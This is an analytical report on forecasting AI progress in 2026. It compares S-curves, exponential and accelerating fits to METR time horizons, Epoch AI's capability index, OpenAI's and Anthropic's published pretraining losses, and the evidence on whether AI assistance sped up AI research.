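Epidemics are a useful comparison because scientists understand the mechanism well and the turning point comes within weeks or months. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, when the lockdown was already bending the curve downward. The model fitted these data closely, but the likely futures it produced included both a peak and continued exponential growth at a slower rate. It gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak.

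The peak came around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain's closure of all non-essential businesses on 30 March may have changed the outcome. But it shows that a bend in a growth curve is poor evidence of a coming peak. Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial, error-free data, and the possible paths still spread widely. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

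Studies of other outbreaks found that turning points become clear only after they have passed. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, according to *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, analysts could have detected three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. The estimated size of the second wave rose from 223 cases to 271 within four days, then settled near 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports the same pattern for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended just past the turning point.

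Nobody knows an upper limit on where AI progress would level off, whereas epidemiologists at least know that an epidemic can't infect more people than there are.

### An S-curve for AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but with a turning point far in the future.

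Much of the disagreement comes from the scale on which each fit measures error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while this S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes. Suppose a curve misses two horizons by 20%, one of 4 minutes and one of 160. The two misses count equally in logarithms, but in squared minutes the second counts 1,600 times as much as the first. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the earlier years, when the data mostly showed exponential growth.

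The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its curve to minimize error measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them. They said they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

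Their second model offers a mechanism by multiplying two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers add on top. They estimate that the first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. If each new S-curve takes off as the last one flattens, their product can look exponential for a long time. On this view, exponential progress lasts only as long as researchers keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and the charts cannot show whether they will.

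The single S-curve failed quickly. Two months after the supposed turning point, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The curve turns at half its ceiling, so the ceiling could hardly have been above five hours. By March 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate is shaky, and falls to seven hours and 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. Even the lower figure is too high for the curve, and by November the leading models had horizons of about a working week.

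Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this forecast first in a list of S-curves that flattened too early. Next are official forecasts that repeatedly showed solar power growth levelling off, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. But the first forecast's failure rules out only a low ceiling, because a horizon of 40 hours is almost equally compatible with a ceiling of 1,000 hours and with no ceiling.

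The essay suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust any model of the mechanism. The law predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it survives another x years is t/(t + x). If we count from 2019, AI progress had been on trend for about seven years, so the chance of the trend ending within two more was 2/9, or 22%. But this result depends heavily on the starting date. The law counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and many analysts see a change in 2024. If we count from then, the chance of another change within two years is roughly one half.

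### Choosing dates, models and breaks

An ordinary trend line also depends on its starting date. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. It would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in early 2030 at the long-run doubling time of about seven months, or in mid-2028 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A trend fitted only to recent models reflects current methods better, but it rests on fewer models and is more sensitive to a temporary burst of progress.

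*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is an extreme example of choosing which models to include. It projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 with a trend line that uses only 10 of the 32 models in METR's data, those with "gpt" in their names. The line leaves out every Claude model and OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were important early reasoning models, but includes gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The chart plots all 32 models, so readers can see which ones the line leaves out.

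Most analysts use record-setting models, which show what the best available AI can do. But the position of even a single record depends on how the analyst fits the curve. When METR edited its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. Surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to 50% only at longer task lengths. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

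A trend can also break. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to each index, placing the join at the date that best fit the data. Growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If these were the same event, the estimates of its date differ by six months and the estimates of its size by a factor of two. The date also affects which explanations are plausible, because the first reasoning model came out only in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI.

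Allowing a break always improves the fit to existing points, because it gives the curve more freedom. Statisticians can penalise the extra freedom, but it is better to check whether the more flexible curve also predicts points that were not used to fit it.

### Curves that bend upward

People who expect a takeoff face the same difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's task results up to GPT-5.2, and all four matched those results about equally well. One of the curves is called "linear" because the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line, which means the doubling time is constant.

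| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (an S-curve) | Almost never | Almost never |

Each date is an average with a wide range around it. For example, the 95% range for when the quadratic curve reaches 125 years runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly differed from what Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about it.

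The same uncertainty could mask a slowdown. Using the linear curve, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. When the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 113, its growth rate has fallen by about 11%. That would lengthen a doubling time of 4.3 months to 4.8 months, which is well within the range.

Small differences in curvature have large effects because they compound. Suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If d is 1, the doubling time never changes. If d is 0.92 and the first doubling takes 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6/(1 − 0.92) = 45 months. Yet the second doubling would take 3.3 months instead of 3.6, a difference of nine days, which is far too small for any current measurement of time horizons to detect.

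The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a similar parameter. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing it from 0.92 to 1 delays the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Under another set of the project's assumptions, changing it from 0.85 to 1 delays the arrival from December 2027 to November 2034.

One argument suggests that the curve will eventually bend upward. An AI that could do everything people can would be able to handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. METR (2026) accepts this as a good argument but notes that there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend. The argument supports a value of d below 1 at some point, but it doesn't establish whether that value is 0.99 or 0.85, or when the bend begins.

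### Testing the curves on later models

Moss's comparison measured how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit, but those results came from the same period as the rest. METR did something similar when it left out one family of tasks at a time to compare ways of estimating horizons. Such tests, called cross-validation, can show that a curve describes the period it was fitted to, but a forecaster also needs to know how well it would have predicted later results.

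Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests this more directly. It uses four metrics:

- **ECI:** the general index, with an extra result for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022.
- **Time horizon:** the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon.
- **Mathematics:** an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to research-level problems.
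- **WeirdML:** an index built from this one benchmark.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, t is years since the first model, and the other values are estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | The pace may change once |
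| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The level becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The time horizon is expressed here as a logarithm, so the linear curve means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, while the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

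The test is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the models that came later. It then added one model at a time to the fit, repeating the comparison each time, until it reached the end of the data. To get the main score, it squared the errors over the six months after each cutoff, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large misses more weight. Epoch AI chose the six-month window before running the test, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data to check the forecasts. Testing against later models removes much of the advantage that flexible curves have, since a curve that follows random wobbles in the past will usually predict badly.

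Epoch AI also varied the choice of models, running the test on record-setting models, on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on two daily series of the best score so far. The daily series prevent a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four cases.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On all three metrics, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward.

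WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The acceleration might therefore be limited to the kinds of work that developers train for. The result might also mean very little, because the data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

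### Why the winner is uncertain

Epoch AI checked whether each top-ranked curve stayed on top by rerunning the comparison without single models, or without a tenth of the days in the daily series. If another curve ranked above it in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch AI counted that curve among the best too. On each metric, several curves that show progress speeding up met this threshold. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that progress sped up than to any claim about the shape of the new trend.

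Two forecasters draw different curves through the same invented series, whose numbers are close to the ECI's. One draws a broken line that starts at 126 and rises 6 points a year for 18 months, then 14 points a year. The other draws a quadratic curve, 126 + 2t + 2.67t² with t in years, which meets the broken line at the start, at the break and at the end of the third year.

| Time | Broken line | Quadratic | Difference |
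|---|---|---|---|
| During the first three years | 126 to 156 | 126 to 156 | Never more than 1.5 |
| Six months later | 163 | 165.7 | 2.7 |
| One year later | 170 | 176.7 | 6.7 |
| Two years later | 184 | 202.7 | 18.7 |

The 90% range for a single model's ECI score is often four to six points wide, so neither past scores nor those from the next six months would reliably distinguish the broken line from the quadratic curve. The broken line is a steady trend that shifted once, while the quadratic curve keeps getting steeper, so two years out their forecasts differ by more than a year of progress.

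This test provides limited evidence about a plateau. All six smooth curves have a constant or rising pace, because Epoch AI ruled out negative values of c in the curves where they would have meant a slowdown. The two curves with breaks could have shown slower progress after the break. But Epoch AI was testing whether AI progress had accelerated and didn't include an S-curve, so the results don't show how well one with a high ceiling would have scored.

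The winning curve also relies on hindsight. No forecaster could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, because none had come out yet. Epoch AI warns that the category is blurred, since several changes came within the same few months. Developers began to use more computing power when models answer questions, relied more on training by trial and error, and taught models to write out their reasoning. The split may describe the data well even if reasoning itself caused only part of the change.

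The three metrics that agree are not fully independent either. They cover many of the same models and focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where a program can't check success.

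## Did AI progress speed up in 2026?

AI progress sped up in 2026 by some measures but not others. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell several times as fast as in earlier years. The highest ECI scores stayed close to the line they have followed since late 2024. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before on the company's own version of that index.

People who accept all these figures still disagree about the cause. AI may have begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI may have been making up for two years in which its large training runs failed. The loss curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss. In late 2025, Anthropic may have reached a stage of training that OpenAI had reached a year earlier. People who think AI is speeding up research usually expect faster progress in 2027 than people who credit OpenAI's recovery or Anthropic's late start.

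### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested every model on the same unseen text from its own codebase. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

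Some of the values appear in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a short news summary. Others appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese press report. The last column shows each loss as the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (a geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
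| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 (2024–2025) | 0.902–0.904 | about 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the data for released models. The fit was best when the lines met in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

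Under a scaling law, the yearly fall in loss should instead shrink if a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year. Each increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the amount removed gets smaller. Something must have changed at OpenAI, either how much computing power it put into pretraining or how well it used that power.

The ratio of seven is less informative than it looks, because the earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes in it can change the ratio greatly. Nearly all of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then the curve went almost flat. Without GPT-3.5, the earlier slope would be even closer to zero and the ratio even larger. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra falls by 0.041 a year, so the recent pace is nearly four times OpenAI's average since early 2023.

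The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka concludes from the full series in this chart that pretraining has not plateaued, although anyone who had seen the chart at the end of 2025 would probably have called it a plateau. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he writes that pretraining remained important while reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, got most of the attention.

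### Was OpenAI catching up?

Two days after METR's analysis, LessWrong forum user gw offered an explanation that doesn't require help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it. According to gw, it is widely known in the field that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, it had a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

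According to gw, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. It also had far more computing power than its last successful large run had used, so it could then scale up several times in quick succession. Five to six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, gw guesses. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for one or two more, possibly overlapping.

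OpenAI's naming habits are consistent with this explanation. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, most of the company's models are modifications of one another, built on a small number of base models, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how they are related. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places. The flat stretch may therefore contain few separate attempts at a better base model, and several of its points may reflect the same training run.

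Part of the fall in 2026 also repeated earlier progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. So about a fifth of the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, from 0.904 to 0.876, repeated progress that OpenAI had already made, and the rest was new.

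If the exponents of the 2022 Chinchilla law applied to this data, whether a larger training run alone could have covered that distance would depend on the irreducible loss. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate that loss from the published figures.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Extra compute needed to go from 0.904 to 0.761 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times |
| 0.6 | about 60 times |

Better methods can replace some of the compute. A company that had spent two years unable to use its new chips effectively might well get a threefold gain immediately. A sixtyfold gain would also take a lot of research progress, and gw's account includes two years of it.

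If gw is right, the steep fall is a one-off gain. The loss should keep falling quickly until OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips, and then fall more slowly. But gw doesn't estimate the size of the backlog, so the account could fit several more months of rapid progress. That makes it hard to refute soon.

### Could the chart mislead?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a result of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

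Mowshowitz also reports a concern about vocabulary size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used about 200,000. A larger vocabulary lets a model cover the same text in fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

Suppose the old vocabulary splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910 for the file, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token adds up to 859. The real improvement is about 6%, but the chart shows less than 1%. An uncorrected vocabulary change like this would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, and so exaggerate the bend.

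A switch to longer tokens wouldn't explain the drop in loss in 2026. OpenAI would have needed to switch back to shorter ones. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without any real improvement, the new vocabulary would have to split the same code into 19% more tokens.

A small test set is also unlikely to be the cause by itself. All the models read the same files, so unusually easy or hard files would affect every model. Random errors would more likely scatter the points around the trend than push several successive models in one direction.

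The choice of text is a more serious problem. The test measures how well models predict OpenAI's code, and a company that adds more code to its training data will do better on it without necessarily improving at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as a typical example of current pretraining work. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in arguing against using loss as a safety limit, listed changes that can worsen the measured loss without harming the finished model, such as altering how quickly the learning rate falls near the end of training or letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. If OpenAI made the opposite kind of change in early 2026, part of the measured improvement would not reflect a better model.

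None of this explains the whole break. To explain all of it, an artefact would have to appear in early 2026 and grow for nine months, while models with lower losses also became much better at mathematics. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. The break's existence is much more certain than its size, and nobody has shown that loss on other kinds of text fell by as much.

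### Did AI do some of the research?

The explanation that matters most for a takeoff is that AI systems made OpenAI's researchers more productive, and there is a plausible way for this to happen. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

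Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, points out that much of this data work is training models on different texts and comparing the results. An automated researcher could do that, because each experiment produces a score. Patel and Han warn that their largest runs used only 10^19 operations. Large models have room for much more text, including poor text, so they may gain less from careful selection.

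The dates are a problem for this explanation. If Spud was ready around March 2026 and took three to four months to train, the run began in November or December 2025, and OpenAI must have chosen most of its design and data earlier still. The best agents METR had tested by then had a time horizon of about five hours and had only just appeared, so they can have contributed little to the first part of the fall. AI agents could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose base model OpenAI trained months later with stronger assistants.

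OpenAI's own post suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive "as soon as 2027", so the company probably didn't think the avalanche had begun in February 2026 either.

If AI help is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at least as fast as it has since February, because the assistants keep getting better. Other companies with equally good agents should also see their losses start falling faster within a few months. Whether AI help could then speed up its own improvement depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

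### Why the ECI didn't bend

Benchmark scores don't show the bend one would expect if OpenAI's base models had improved so abruptly. In October 2026 the best models were within about a point of the ECI's existing trend line. The METR Capability Index (MCI) shows no break at that date either. Kinniment and colleagues used this index in the November update of METR's measurements.

Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in the quality of their base, and some reasoning models gain much more than others from the tokens they write before answering. The ECI and the MCI let a model write as much as it needs, so benchmark scores depend on both qualities. OpenAI's models have improved through different mixes of the two at different times.

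The following invented figures show how this could hide a bend.

| Period | ECI points a year from a better base | ECI points a year from better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2026 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Real scores fit the first row surprisingly well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Pachocki had proposed that companies adopt common loss limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss misses everything reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. The evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the AECI, on which 机器之心 gives these scores:

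| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The scores of OpenAI's models rose 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. They rose another 27 points over the next nineteen months, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.14. Scores therefore rose faster when the base models were barely improving. GPT-4.5 had a better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

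The METR note's explanation is still only a hypothesis. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The explanation also works only if one source of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up, by just enough to keep the overall trend straight. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen because a company has a limited number of researchers and chips and moved some of them from reinforcement learning back to pretraining.

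Researchers could test for a speed-up by giving all of OpenAI's models the same short limit on output and checking whether scores start rising faster in early 2026. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, a result that Kaplan accepts. However, it has not published a dated series of scores under a fixed output limit.

Loss, like the ECI, has no natural unit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is therefore not evidence that the growth rate of ability changed sevenfold.

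### Anthropic's curve is gentler

Kaplan's reply also included Anthropic's own losses since 2023. Their values can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company used its own text and units, but the shapes of the curves can. The yearly fall over several periods can be roughly estimated from the losses that 机器之心 lists. One passage there dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it in November, so the estimate uses November.

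| From | To | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.248 to 0.237 | 0.044 |
| Internal model (August 2026) | Internal model (November 2026) | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

From April to November 2026, the released models improved on average at almost exactly the old pace. The speed-up is visible only from August onward, in a handful of data points over three months, and is slightly larger among Anthropic's unreleased models.

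Mixing released and internal models in one trend can also exaggerate the speedup. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, loss falls by 0.043 a year, twice the earlier rate. But Anthropic's August internal model had a loss of 0.238, about the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Switching from a released model to an internal one therefore adds about three months of progress to the trend by itself. Cotra and colleagues avoided this problem in OpenAI's data by leaving out the internal model.

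METR has since concluded that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the difference may be partly due to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's hardly moved. If gw's explanation is right, we would expect OpenAI to make a large jump after those years and Anthropic to make a small one, as they did. If AI assistance had caused most of OpenAI's break, Anthropic should have had a break of similar size, since its models were among the best coding agents available.

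Larger training runs explain little of Anthropic's progress. Kaplan and Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some that set records, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. Kaplan attributes most of the gains to better algorithms. Compute still matters for experiments, reinforcement learning and making artificial training data, so a small final training run does not imply a small budget.

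### METR's look inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from data the public can't see. In October 2026 METR examined internal records at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

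Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. METR also acknowledged that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

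Anthropic had been close to the same conclusion for months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report the company wrote in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

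Two groups with access to the data arrived at about the same number. They are a much weaker check on each other's account of the cause, because they relied on the same records and the same people. Some of those people disagreed about the cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor, and another put it among the two biggest. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

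### One speed-up per company?

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a simpler account in a comment on the METR assessment, posted on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024. The comment splits the ECI by company. The slope of the overall trend roughly doubled in 2024, a change that Epoch AI also ties to the first reasoning models. In nostalgebraist's breakdown, only OpenAI sped up at that point. It then held most of the records, so its trend and the industry's became nearly the same. Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too.

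OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once. The industry as a whole did not double its pace twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before 2024. OpenAI's doubling came with large-scale reinforcement learning, and nobody credited it to AI assistants, because the agents of 2024 were too weak; nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling a year later shouldn't have the same cause. On this view, Anthropic's new pace should stay constant, and there is no reason to expect another doubling.

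Anthropic's loss curve gives this account some support. Reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores without changing the pretraining loss, and for most of 2026 the loss of Anthropic's released models fell no faster than before. The doubling of the company's pace therefore seems to have come mostly from changes made after pretraining. METR was confident that Anthropic had not started expanding its training compute faster, but that doesn't rule out late reinforcement learning, because the company could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

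The timing fits less well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a loss of 0.279, yet their AECI scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The last step came in February 2025 with Anthropic's first reasoning model, months before the break that nostalgebraist describes. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have introduced the method in early 2025 but not scaled it up seriously until towards the end of the year. That is possible, but only Anthropic's records could confirm it, and the people who saw them mostly preferred AI assistance as the explanation.

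Whether the slope doubled is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart of AECI scores with different trend lines. dprkay assumed that Mythos Preview, the first of a larger and much stronger family of models, brought a sudden gain and then helped Anthropic's researchers work somewhat faster. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well. The factor is 1.69 if the faster trend starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which allows time for the effects to show.

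Within the first year, a doubled pace is hard to tell apart from a small jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. Suppose the AECI used to rise 14.5 points a year. After nine months at double that pace, it would be 21.8 points higher. With a jump of 4 points and then 1.63 times the old pace, it would be 21.7 points higher. It would take another year for the two lines to differ by more than 5 points.

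The choice of models also changes the slope. Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year, and the larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. These trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been using Mythos models to train Opus models, which would let the Opus line catch up once and then flatten.

dprkay accepts that Anthropic's pace is now about double, but thinks that it was nearer 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. Anthropic's later figures are compatible with that. Its internal models went from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points where a slope of 29 a year would give about 7. Three scores over three months are too few to establish a further speed-up, and the August model was hardly better than one that Anthropic released in the same month.

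Several other inputs were growing at the same time. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. By mid-August, the top 10% of OpenAI researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 worth of output a day, double the level of five weeks earlier. Spending cannot keep doubling every five weeks for long. If its growth caused part of the speed-up, that part will end, even though AI did the work.

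### What would settle the cause

On the published evidence, the best explanation for the start of OpenAI's steep fall is that the company was recovering from failed runs. This explains the date, the flat years before it and Anthropic's smoother curve, and AI agents arrived too late to design the first of the new base models. The case for AI assistance is stronger for the second half of 2026, and stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. That case depends on METR's judgment about evidence that isn't public, and late reinforcement learning is a serious alternative explanation. The causes can also combine, since better AI assistants could help a company recover from failed runs faster.

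Companies already hold most of the data that would help to separate the explanations.

| Missing data | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which Raschka asks for | Whether larger runs or better methods produced the fall |
| Loss per character of text, on prose as well as code | How much of the bend comes from tokens or from more training on code |
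| Start dates of OpenAI's training runs | Which agents its researchers had when they designed each model |
| Benchmark scores with a fixed limit on output | Whether better use of output hid a break in the ECI |
| Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning, by month | Whether its speed-up followed a late expansion of that method |
| Loss curves from Google and other companies | Whether they bent at the same time |

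A loss curve from a company with strong agents and no history of failed runs would be especially useful. If it bent sharply in 2026, gw's explanation would be much less convincing.

OpenAI's next releases will help show which slope is right, even if nobody publishes anything else, because the possible trend lines diverge quickly from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 in November 2026.

| Fall per year | Basis | Released models reach 0.70 | Loss in November 2027 |
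|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's line since February 2026 | April 2027 | 0.61 |
| 0.041 | Average since GPT-4 | May 2028 | 0.72 |
| 0.022 | METR's line before 2026 | August 2029 | 0.74 |

The slowest of these paths is already unlikely, because OpenAI's internal model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November 2026. If the company releases that model within a year, it will beat the path's figure for November 2027. A loss near 0.70 by spring would mean that the fast pace had lasted more than a year. That wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, but each further model on the steep line would make two years of stored-up research a less convincing explanation.

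## Will more scale keep bringing gains?

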